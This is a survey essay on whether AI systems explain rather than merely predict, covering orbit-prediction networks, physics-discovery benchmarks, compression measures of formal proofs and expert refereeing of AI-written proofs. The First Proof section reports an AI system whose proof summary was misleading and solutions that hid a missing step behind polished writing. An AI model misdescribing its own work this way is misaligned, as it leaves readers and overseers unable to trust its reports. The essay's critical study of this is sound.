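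The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), proposes that good explanations are hard to vary. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld and her mother grieves. A storyteller could replace the grief with revenge, or Persephone with another goddess, and the story would account for winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary. It implies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, and nobody can drop that consequence and keep the rest of the explanation. We can test an AI system's explanation by changing its details and seeing whether it still fits the data. This helps expose bad explanations, but it is hard to turn into a score because there is no agreed way to count the variations.

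Henk de Regt ties understanding to what scientists can do. On this view, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly. Someone who pictures a gas as particles bouncing around a sealed container can see that heating it will raise the pressure, because the particles hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on who is using the theory, so testing for it requires human subjects. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues apply almost the same criterion to machine-produced theories in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024). They point out that scientists don't submit brain measurements along with their theories. Similarly, a network whose workings nobody can follow might still produce a theory that people can use.

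Mathematics needs its own tests, since nobody can intervene to change a mathematical fact. Mark Steiner argued in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property of something in the theorem, and that changing this property yields a related theorem. In the L-shape proof about odd numbers, that property is the difference between neighbouring squares, and replacing the squares with cubes gives the theorem about shells. A machine would pass such a test by identifying the property in a proof it had not seen and stating what follows when the property changes.

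Marc Lange focuses instead on the features of a theorem that people find striking. If a polynomial equation with real coefficients has the solution a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, then a − bi is also a solution. A long calculation can confirm this but leave the symmetry looking like a coincidence. The explanatory proof uses the fact that i and −i play exactly the same role in arithmetic, so swapping them throughout turns one solution into the other. For Lange, a proof explains a striking feature of a theorem if it uses a similar feature of the set-up. A machine could find such proofs reliably only if it could tell which features its readers would find striking.

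### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the rule that they move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, the same force that makes objects fall to the ground. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a study from Harvard and MIT, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets and then tested whether it had learned anything about the force that explains their orbits.

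Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

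The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law this is Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points. Most of the forces the network gave for the other points were badly wrong, though 1% should have been plenty if it already relied on masses and distances.

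To test whether the network's answers followed some other law, Vafa and colleagues trained it on force strengths from thousands more systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, on five samples of its answers and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include distance. These formulas describe the network's outputs, and nobody found them inside the network. But when the researchers gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

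The network fails Kitcher's test most clearly, because it behaved as if each sample had its own law of gravity. It also fails Woodward's, as nobody could use those formulas to work out what would happen if a planet were twice as far from its sun.

A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass, so the network could not have inferred the planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires, from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues made the test fairer by supplying the force at two points on each test orbit, which is enough to fix the unknown constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths carry information about both masses. The formula for that network's answers was m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

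Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason for the failure. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The original training rewarded only the next move, so the network had learned enough about the board to predict that. In the same way, a network can predict a planet's next position without representing the force on it.

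### Replies to the orbit study

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* largely accepts the result but objects that the network was about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models of the time. But Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three of those larger models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the numbers at the other positions. In their sample prompt, the planet's distance from the sun falls from about 27.0 to 25.6, so under Newton's law the numbers should rise by about 11%. Most of the models' answers were poor.

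The language-model test is weaker evidence than the main experiment. The researchers supplied the orbits, although The Algorithmic Bridge describes the models as predicting them accurately while inventing strange forces. Filling in hundreds of numbers without a calculator tests arithmetic as well as physics. Newton's law was in all three models' training text and they would have stated it if asked, so they failed to recognise that it applied.

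The best reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned this. When Liu and colleagues looked for a map of space inside the trained network, a circular orbit came out as four blurry clumps. A network with such a poor map can't reliably work out distances, let alone forces.

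They then trained networks on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. What these networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they were given. A network given the last 100 positions did roughly what Kepler did. The researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, but the force less well. When a network was given only the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse less well.

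There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

where r(t) is its position now and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A network that sees two positions has to supply the acceleration itself, and acceleration is force divided by mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two. They showed that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but a good part of the physics was in the set-up. They also kept the sun's mass fixed throughout, so the experiment could not show whether the network would give the right answer for a heavier sun.

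The Kepler-like networks made the better long-range predictions, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than two points are. Anyone choosing between the networks on accuracy alone would have rejected the more Newtonian ones.

A similar gap exists in systems that act. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three leading designs for networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions. On simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, none of the designs succeeded by modelling the dynamics faithfully. One design also had components trained directly on reward. When the researchers removed these and made it plan with its learned dynamics alone, the versions that learned from images did much worse at swinging up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, because the removed components had been making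 up for a poor model of the physics.

### Proteins and galaxies

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Kaiser and colleagues call its accuracy superhuman, but note that the program can't directly contribute to the theory of how proteins fold. They quote the chemist Alan Fersht, who said that working out the pathway by which a protein folds is a different type of challenge from predicting its final structure.

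Woodward's test shows more precisely where AlphaFold falls short as an explanation. A biologist can change an amino acid in the sequence and run the program again, so it does answer some "what if" questions, correctly or not. But its inputs don't include temperature or acidity, either of which can make a real protein unfold. It also doesn't identify the forces that hold the structure together. The Algorithmic Bridge guesses that AlphaFold is more like Kepler than Newton, which seems fair on these grounds, since Kepler described the elliptical orbits that Newton still had to explain. Kaiser and colleagues likewise see such programs as useful, like microscopes, for finding facts that scientists can then try to explain.

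Having the right equations isn't always enough to explain something either. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) uses the evolution of galaxies as an example. Astronomers already know the laws of gravity, fluid flow and radiation that govern it, and their simulations closely reproduce many observations. But to understand galaxies, they also need to know which paths lead to the structures they observe, how events on small scales affect larger scales, and which features matter. Ting and colleagues say that papers in which AI rediscovers Newton's laws have had little effect on astronomy because few astronomers are trying to derive fundamental equations.

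A defender of Woodward could reply that a good simulation does explain. An astronomer can switch off the heating from a galaxy's central black hole in the simulation, run it again and see whether too many stars form. This intervention shows what the number of stars depends on. But the simulation doesn't supply de Regt's kind of understanding, the ability to see in advance roughly how a run will turn out. Astronomers get this by comparing many runs and finding the pattern in them. Ting and colleagues add that astronomers must be able to convey this understanding to others, who can then reconstruct it. An AI system could help with any of this, but it would have to do more than find the equations or run them faster.

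### Laws and mechanisms that AI systems have proposed

The orbit network could not run experiments, and nobody asked it for a theory. Newer studies let language models experiment and ask them to explain what they find. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduces 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In some, the force between particles fades unusually fast, and in others invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Over several rounds, a model chooses where to place test particles and observes how they move. It then submits a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in plain language.

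The researchers scored the program and the explanation separately. They ran the program on new particles, and a language model graded the explanation against an expert's list of what it should contain. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models, passed both parts in 26% of its attempts. For half of the worlds, it passed both at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 wrote the most accurate programs, with about a fifth of Opus's error, but its explanations scored no better (0.59 against Opus's 0.61, within the margin of error). After four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. The grader was an older Claude model, which could have favoured other Claude models, but it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher than Opus's when the models had fewer rounds.

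Both developers have since released stronger models. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) gave twelve models a harder task in October. Each model could push, throw and build things in a simulated room, but nobody told it that one law of physics had been altered, or even that it should look for laws. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law correctly, including the conditions under which it applied, and the model's own experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra made the discovery in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did.

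GPT-6 Astra's successes look a good deal like science. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided. They could have swapped colours, or each could have flipped to the other colour independently. GPT-6 Astra tested this by making two red balls collide. A swap would leave both red, while a flip would turn both blue. They stayed red, which meant the first two had swapped colours. In another room, a hidden force drove a red ball northwards, but pushing or throwing any object paused the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start moving again, dropped the test it had planned and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but carried on with its original plan.

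When GPT-6 Astra failed, it was usually because the law it stated was incomplete. Its experiments supported its claims in 97.6% of reports, but it often stopped before finding out, for instance, how an attraction changed with distance. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate support. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was noticing that there was something to explain. Prior knowledge can also make this harder to notice. *SciGame* (2026) pairs real laws with altered versions to test whether a system follows the evidence rather than the law it already knows.

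Unlike the designers of these simulations, scientists in working laboratories may not know the answer. In two cases from 2025, experiments supported AI proposals. The first concerns pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how one family of these elements had reached so many different species. The top-ranked proposal from Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini language model, was that the elements attach to the tails of many different viruses. A virus's tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Penadés's team had already confirmed this mechanism in experiments but had not published it.

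That is a mechanism in Woodward's sense, since it implies that a different tail would carry the DNA into different bacteria. The idea was less of a leap than it first appeared, because most of the pieces were already in print. *New Scientist* reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had shown that these elements take tails from viruses. The team had not yet realized that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell, and so from viruses that infect other species. The AI system made that connection much faster than the experts had.

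In the second case, the experiment came after the proposal. Researchers at Google and Yale used a model trained on gene activity in single cells to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked silmitasertib, which scientists had not previously reported to have this effect. The researchers tested the drug in the laboratory on human cells of a type the model had not seen in training. It had no effect on its own, but when they combined it with a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, the cells displayed about 50% more of the molecules that make them visible to the immune system. The model had correctly predicted the effect of an intervention and the condition it depended on. It did not explain how the drug produces the effect, which the researchers then set out to investigate.

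## Measuring how well a proof is organised

A formal proof contains every step of its argument, so researchers can count the steps and see how often the same piece recurs, even though they can't change the theorem to test an explanation of why it holds. Much of the recent work on such measurements starts from the idea that good mathematics compresses arguments. For example, mathematicians prove a lemma, or minor theorem, once and then cite it in other proofs instead of repeating its steps. This idea resembles Kitcher's view that science explains many phenomena with few patterns of argument, but it is easier to measure.

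### How far a few names can reach

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, start from ordinary numerals. Suppose that 1 is the only symbol we have and that we write numbers by adding ones, so that 999 takes 999 symbols. If we also have names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, then 999 is nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, which takes 27 symbols. They measure the gain with an expansion function:

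f(s) = the largest r such that s symbols are enough to write any number up to r

Without names for the powers of ten, f(s) is s. With them, f(9) is 18, f(18) is 198 and f(27) is 1,998, so nine more symbols multiply f(s) by about ten. For powers of any base b, Aksenov and colleagues prove that f(s) grows like b^(s/(b−1)). This takes very few names, since six cover the powers of ten up to a million.

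Numbers are a special case because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Order matters in a string of letters, so names help much less. The letters a and b alone can form more than a million strings of twenty letters, and a short list of names can shorten only a few of them. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, f(s) stays below a constant multiple of s. Making f(s) much larger than that takes exponentially many names, which nobody could learn.

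A formal proof looks like a string because the order of its steps matters. Their thesis is that valid deductions as a whole behave like arbitrary strings, but the tiny part that people find and value behaves like the numbers. A proof that some large, arbitrary logic formula has no solution is one example of mathematics that resists compression. They expected such a proof to require something close to a search through every case. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has since shown that the search can be shorter than that for puzzles like 3-SAT, though it may still be long.

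They tested the thesis on the Lean library Mathlib, in a version from October 2025 with about 464,000 definitions, theorems and other entries. For each entry they recorded its written length, its depth (the number of layers of names beneath it) and its unwrapped length, which is the number of symbols left after replacing every name with what it stands for until only basic symbols remain. The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, while the median written length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens (words and symbols) at almost any depth. The entry with the greatest unwrapped length, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would have about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

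This pattern fits the numerals but not arbitrary strings. Part of the pattern is nearly automatic, though, because an entry that refers twice to something one layer down is at least twice as long as that thing when both are unwrapped. Aksenov and colleagues compared Mathlib with simple models, not with machine-written mathematics. They also don't know which of Mathlib's names account for most of the compression, which they regard as a deep open problem.

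They go on to propose two scores that could tell an AI system which mathematics is worth exploring:

taste = (unwrapped statement + unwrapped proof) / (written statement + written proof)

interest = written proof / written statement

Fermat's Last Theorem should score well on interest, since its statement fits on one line and its proof is very long. But the taste and interest scores both fail in obvious ways. One abbreviation in Mathlib is seven tokens long and expands to about 10⁴⁸ symbols, so it would get an extremely high taste score even though it adds almost nothing to the library. The interest score can be gamed deliberately, for example with the theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, where k is a huge number with a short description. The statement is short, but a result by Pavel Pudlák implies that any proof within the system needs at least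 roughly √k symbols. Aksenov and colleagues concede that few people would find such theorems very interesting.

The paper's remedy adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It models a reader who usually moves from a theorem to one of the results it relies on, but sometimes jumps to an entry with high taste or interest. The more often this reader visits an entry, the higher its score. That should favour results that support a lot of other mathematics, but the paper does not compare the scores with human judgements.

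### Readable programs and readable proofs

Programmers have a similar problem with code that works but nobody can follow. In the 1980s Stan Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis on getting computers to understand programs. His system searched a program for patterns from a library and replaced each with a call to a named subroutine, which he hoped would make the program shorter and easier to understand. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests treating OpenAI's opaque proofs the same way.

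Letovsky proposes judging a proof by its size relative to a shared library. If the library defines a group, a proof can mention groups without defining them, so a proof's size depends on what its author assumes readers know. The author can shorten the proof further by naming a pattern that recurs in it. An AI system that never names such patterns will write proofs that are longer and probably harder to follow. Letovsky also wonders which library would best compress all of known mathematics, since historical accident shaped much of the present one.

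Letovsky expects many people to object that size alone can't measure how well a proof is organised, and replies that the other qualities people mention, such as elegance, symmetry and abstraction, often make a proof smaller too. This is a plausible argument by analogy, but the essay contains no evidence from readers of proofs.

### A worked example of realised compression

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the available compression AI systems achieve. Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from the 524 in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics, which was about as many as a MacBook Air could handle. The 96 projects contain about 36,000 theorems.

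Aryal compared these with Mathlib, whose contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them, and with two human research projects, one on a theorem of Carleson about Fourier series and the other on turning a sphere inside out. The two projects are a useful second comparison because the people working on them, like OpenAI's systems, were trying to prove particular results rather than polish a library.

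The measurements use the complete proof that Lean's kernel checks, which is a tree with one node for each step. They focus on how the author uses intermediate claims. For example, to prove that a ≤ c + 1 when a ≤ b and b ≤ c, an author might first prove that a ≤ c and then use that to reach the result. Logicians call such a claim a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that cuts can always be removed from proofs in standard logic by copying the proof of each claim into every place that uses it. This can make a proof impractically long. The philosopher George Boolos gave an inference whose proof takes a few pages with cuts but would not fit into the physical universe without them.

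Every proof therefore has a version without claims, and Aryal compares the original with that version. This is a good choice because a comparison between two versions of the same proof depends much less on Mathlib's conventions. Some versions without claims are more than 2³⁰⁰ times as long as the original, so Aryal's program calculates their exact size without writing them out.

Naming a piece of a proof takes steps of its own. A piece that has p steps and occurs u times takes up u × p steps without a name. With a name, it takes p steps for its proof, one for each use and one for the naming, or p + u + 1 in total.

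Suppose a proof has 100 steps once we remove all its claims. A 20-step piece occurs three times, a 17-step piece occurs twice, and there are six other steps. Naming only the 20-step piece replaces 60 steps with 24, which brings the total to 64. Naming only the 17-step piece replaces 34 steps with 20, for a total of 86. Naming both pieces brings the total to 50.

Aryal counts compression in bits, where one bit means halving the length. Here the available compression is log₂(100/50), or 1 bit. An author who named only the 17-step piece achieved log₂(100/86), about 0.22 bits, and so realised 22% of what was available. An author who named only the 20-step piece realised 64%. For a whole collection of proofs, the formula is

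realised share = Σ log₂(S/A) / Σ log₂(S/G)

where S is the length without claims, A the length with those of the author's claims that save space, and G the length after a program has named every repeated piece it finds worth naming. A better program might find more, in which case the true shares are lower.

A claim that the author uses only once makes the proof two steps longer. The formula leaves out such claims, but Aryal counts them separately. If the author who named the 17-step piece also made eight claims used once each, the written proof would have 86 + 16 = 102 steps, more than the version with no claims.

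### What the comparison found

| Proofs of at least 10 steps | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Are longer with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Realised share of available compression | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Realised share where the proof uses no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

OpenAI's systems are not unusual among AI systems. The realised share was 30% for AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition and 14% for a sphere packing formalisation that Math Inc's system Gauss produced.

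Claims make the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of Mathlib's, mostly because far fewer of Mathlib's proofs contain any claims. Among proofs that contain a claim, the claims add length in about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of Mathlib's. So human authors also make claims that save no space, presumably to show readers where the argument is going, but OpenAI's systems do so in many more proofs. A count of steps can't show whether these claims help readers or clutter the proof.

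The realised shares are better evidence of poor organisation, but automation affects them a lot. The Lean command `omega`, for example, settles questions of integer arithmetic by writing a complete justification into the proof. This justification can be long and repetitive, and the author can't name any piece inside it. OpenAI's systems use automation in 21% of their proofs, against 4% in Mathlib. Aryal found that automation accounts for most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs, and that once it is set aside, they are no more compressible by their own claims than Mathlib's. The fairer comparison is therefore 55% against 86%.

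That gap is real but modest. If we pick one OpenAI project and one Mathlib project at random and look only at proofs without automation, OpenAI's has the higher realised share about 36% of the time. The effects on proof length are also small. Averaged over all proofs, good naming would make OpenAI's about 8% shorter than their versions without claims. The space-saving claims its systems made would alone make the proofs a little over 2% shorter, but the other claims add more than that, so the proofs as written are about 2.5% longer than with no claims. In Mathlib, good naming would save about 3% and the space-saving claims save about 2%. With the other claims included, Mathlib's proofs are still about 1% shorter than with no claims.

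Aryal gives several further reasons for caution. Mathlib has a house style and a different purpose from a project aimed at one result. The human research projects partly control for these differences, and on proofs without automation they do about as well as Mathlib, so polishing alone does not explain OpenAI's lower share. But there are only 11 of them, from two efforts. All the proofs also had to compile with one version of Lean. Longer proofs were more likely to fail, and the sphere-packing collection lost 20% of its theorems this way.

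The two libraries also cover different subjects, which could account for part of any gap between them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a self-contained set of reusable lemmas is harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra.

Claude wrote all the code for the study, at Aryal's direction. One unusually strict check on the code was whether certain measurements obeyed a mathematical theorem, as they must if they are correct. At first they violated it in more than half of the Mathlib proofs to which it applied. This led Aryal to find two errors in the program. After these and a few rarer faults were fixed, the theorem held in every case.

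AI systems may organise proofs badly mainly because nobody has asked them to do better. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants rewrite existing Lean proofs to make them shorter and quicker to check. In *OPAL* (2026), agents told to shorten parts of Mathlib often removed thousands of tokens where a human contributor had removed a few dozen. People keep such changes small so that others can review them, and the median one deletes seven lines. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agents are better editors, but it does show that even Mathlib can still be shortened a lot.

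### AI proofs of Euclid's theorems

Aryal's collections contain proofs of different theorems, which makes it hard to separate style from subject. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and every earlier proposition. It did not receive Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the *Elements* three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

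Li and colleagues measured the similarity between two proofs of a proposition by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The average similarity was about 0.68 between runs of Opus and about 0.37 between Opus's proofs and Euclid's, as given in Thomas Heath's English translation.

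Unsurprisingly, each model's proofs resembled each other more than they resembled Euclid's, but proofs by different models were also generally closer to each other than to Euclid's. However, the study included no proofs by a second human. Two geometers working independently might agree with each other no more than Opus agrees with Euclid, so 0.37 is hard to interpret until somebody measures how closely human geometers agree.

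The kind of citation is more informative. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, against 13% of Euclid's. Part of this gap arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often relies on an assumption without mentioning it. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's route and differed only in level of detail. But even when citing earlier propositions, the models went further back than Euclid did. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up".

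Proposition 5.18 states, in modern terms, that if a/b = c/d then (a + b)/b = (c + d)/d. Euclid assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction from three earlier propositions about ratios. The AI proof cites none of them and works directly from the definition of equal ratios. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions barely changed its proofs. So the models tended to bypass existing lemmas and argue from more basic material, while the systems in Aryal's study failed to turn parts of proofs into named lemmas when that would have been worthwhile. Both used lemmas less than human authors did.

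GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest AI proofs, averaging 375 words, compared with 702 for Fable and 314 for Euclid in translation. But it took a different route from Euclid's in about 35% of propositions, while Fable did so in only 7%. Li and colleagues suspect that relying on much earlier results makes proofs harder to read, though they did not test any readers, and a proof that works from the definitions requires its reader to remember fewer theorems.

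### Which theorems mathematicians single out

A well-organised proof may still be of an uninteresting theorem. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared possible measures of interest with the theorems that mathematicians had singled out by listing them as main results at the top of Mathlib files, including them in lists of important theorems, or giving them names. Gangloff checked how often each measure ranked one of these theorems above a theorem from the same area of mathematics that had not been singled out. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

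The ratio of proof length to statement length, which is essentially the interest score of Aksenov and colleagues, picked out the main results of files 68.5% of the time. The depth of earlier results beneath the theorem did a little better, at 72.5%. A weighted combination of features of the statement and proof reached 78.3%, and adding a language model's assessment raised this to 81.3%. So compression is part of what makes a theorem interesting to mathematicians, but no single ratio fully measures that interest. The weights were nearly the same across areas of mathematics and partly carried over to two other proof assistants.

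Knowing how much later work used a theorem did not improve these predictions. Gangloff did not test the PageRank score, but this result is evidence against the hope that measuring how much depends on a theorem will fix the simpler ratios.

The measures do worst where a system exploring mathematics would need them most. For definitions, features of the definition itself succeeded only 61% of the time. Later use succeeded 68% of the time, but it isn't available when a definition is new. This is awkward for a theory of compression, which relies on well-chosen definitions. Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants of good theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. When the measures could not use the surrounding text, which had been written to lead up to the real theorem, they ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing.

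### Structure and the reader

Aryal's measure counts two pieces of a proof as repetitions only if they are identical. Most lemmas that mathematicians value are general statements that apply to many different cases, and Aryal points out that the measure misses these. In the L-shapes example from the first section, each layer adds n + n + 1 pebbles, but n is different every time, so the layers are not identical. The measure would therefore record no compression from the idea that explains the theorem and leads on to the cubes.

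Shortening a proof can also make it harder to follow, as Sernau's compact and readable editions of the Riemann hypothesis proof suggest. Letovsky and Soloway warned of a related problem in software in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986), where they argued that programmers can misunderstand code when they rely on purely local clues. Someone can know what every named subroutine does and still not see why the program uses them in that order.

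Hamami and Morris argue that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it, which involves working out what each part is for. Counting steps and repetitions can identify proofs that make this needlessly difficult, but researchers have to question readers to find out whether they have reconstructed the plan.

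## How well AI systems explain results to people

The referees of First Proof have probably judged AI explanations of new mathematics more closely than anyone else. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four systems each had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, draft and check a solution. One harness produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. In June, thirty experts refereed them at Harvard. Two or three experts judged each solution without knowing which system wrote it.

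A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. The referees gave no separate grade for exposition. The organisers asked them to comment on the writing, but told them that a correct and comprehensible solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition. So the comments are a much better guide than the grades to how well the systems explained their results.

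### Correct proofs that explain little

Two solutions to a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) earned the top grade. The referees found no mathematical errors in either but didn't enjoy reading them. One referee found the arguments in the first so interleaved and unmotivated that it was hard to check line by line. The second followed the same general strategy as the human solution, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

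ProofCouncil, one of the harnesses, correctly solved a computability problem and included a summary of its strategy in the solution. A referee called the summary "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description" of the argument. The proof didn't depend on the summary, so a proof checker would not have flagged it, but anyone who relied on the summary would have misunderstood how the proof worked.

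Good writing could also hide a missing argument. The referees rejected ChatGPT's solution to a problem about matroids (abstract versions of linear independence). The solution was generally clear, but it covered easy material at length and the crucial step in one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems repeatedly handled routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones. For example, one system explained in its solution that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. The instructions may have encouraged this, since ChatGPT was asked for a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement but not for the main idea.

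Explaining a result can also involve recognising it as a case of something more general. One of the ten problems can be stated using a total weight of 1, divided among several items. Someone keeps each item independently with probability p, so they keep a weight of p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance of keeping a weight of at least p is always at least p, however the weight is divided.

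It isn't true for p = 0.4. If there are three equal items, keeping a weight of at least 0.4 means keeping two or three of them. The chance of that is 3(0.4)²(0.6) + (0.4)³ = 0.352, which is too small.

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, thought the main novelty of their solution was a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. This almost forty-year-old conjecture concerns how many small groups of numbers must have a non-negative sum when the whole list does. A partial result on the conjecture settles the problem for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

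ProofCouncil's solution proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appeared to be new. The proof's main tool was a case of the same conjecture, after a trivial rescaling, but the solution didn't mention this. The solution passed, though the referees listed the omission as a weakness. Without the connection, readers have only the particular values of p and don't know to look up decades of work on the conjecture.

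Some of the writing was good. The referees thought ChatGPT's solution to the computability problem was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one, apart from its missing citations. ProofCouncil also did well on a question about whether a certain kind of space can always be shrunk continuously to a point. It showed that the answer is no by finding a case where the space is a sphere. The other systems also found counterexamples, but ProofCouncil's argument gave a stronger result, and one referee thought its argument was the closest to something a mathematician might write. None of the systems drew a figure for this problem or for one about Möbius bands, although mathematicians in both fields expect figures.

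### Friction and polish

Tao describes much the same faults. He says AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the most interesting part, or even obscures it, and tends to lack the overview that would help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) reports from personal use that models write paragraphs that look reasonable one at a time "while the text as a whole goes nowhere", and that the key point may be hidden in a turn of phrase. These judgements are not fully independent, since Tao discusses First Proof's second batch and Idrissi cites Tao. But Idrissi regularly uses the models for research and is enthusiastic about some of them, so general hostility to AI is unlikely to explain the complaint.

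Tao also thinks the writing in a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of which parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. An AI system that polishes everything equally removes this friction, which can make a text hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

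Terence Tao gives the example of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. Tao found it very frustrating when he was younger and covered it in notes, but struggling through such papers eventually taught him how Bourgain thought. His experience may not generalise, because most readers lack his ability and some presumably gave up. An author can also tell readers which step is hard, and an AI system could do the same if it could identify the steps people find hard.

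There is some experimental evidence that readers learn more when they do some of the work themselves. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), Melumad and Yun report seven experiments with about 10,000 people. Participants who learned about a topic from an AI-written synthesis later wrote sparser and less original advice on it than those who used ordinary web links, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. However, practical advice is very different from proofs, and finding one's own sources takes a different kind of effort from struggling through a proof by the mathematician Jean Bourgain.

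Polished writing can also make criticism harder. Idrissi worries about passages where an extra hypothesis slips in or a theorem is used where it doesn't apply. When a system surrounds one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, finding it takes expertise. ChatGPT made this kind of error in First Proof's problem about random heat flow. It cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which was the very difficulty the proof had to overcome. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

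### Separate marks for exposition

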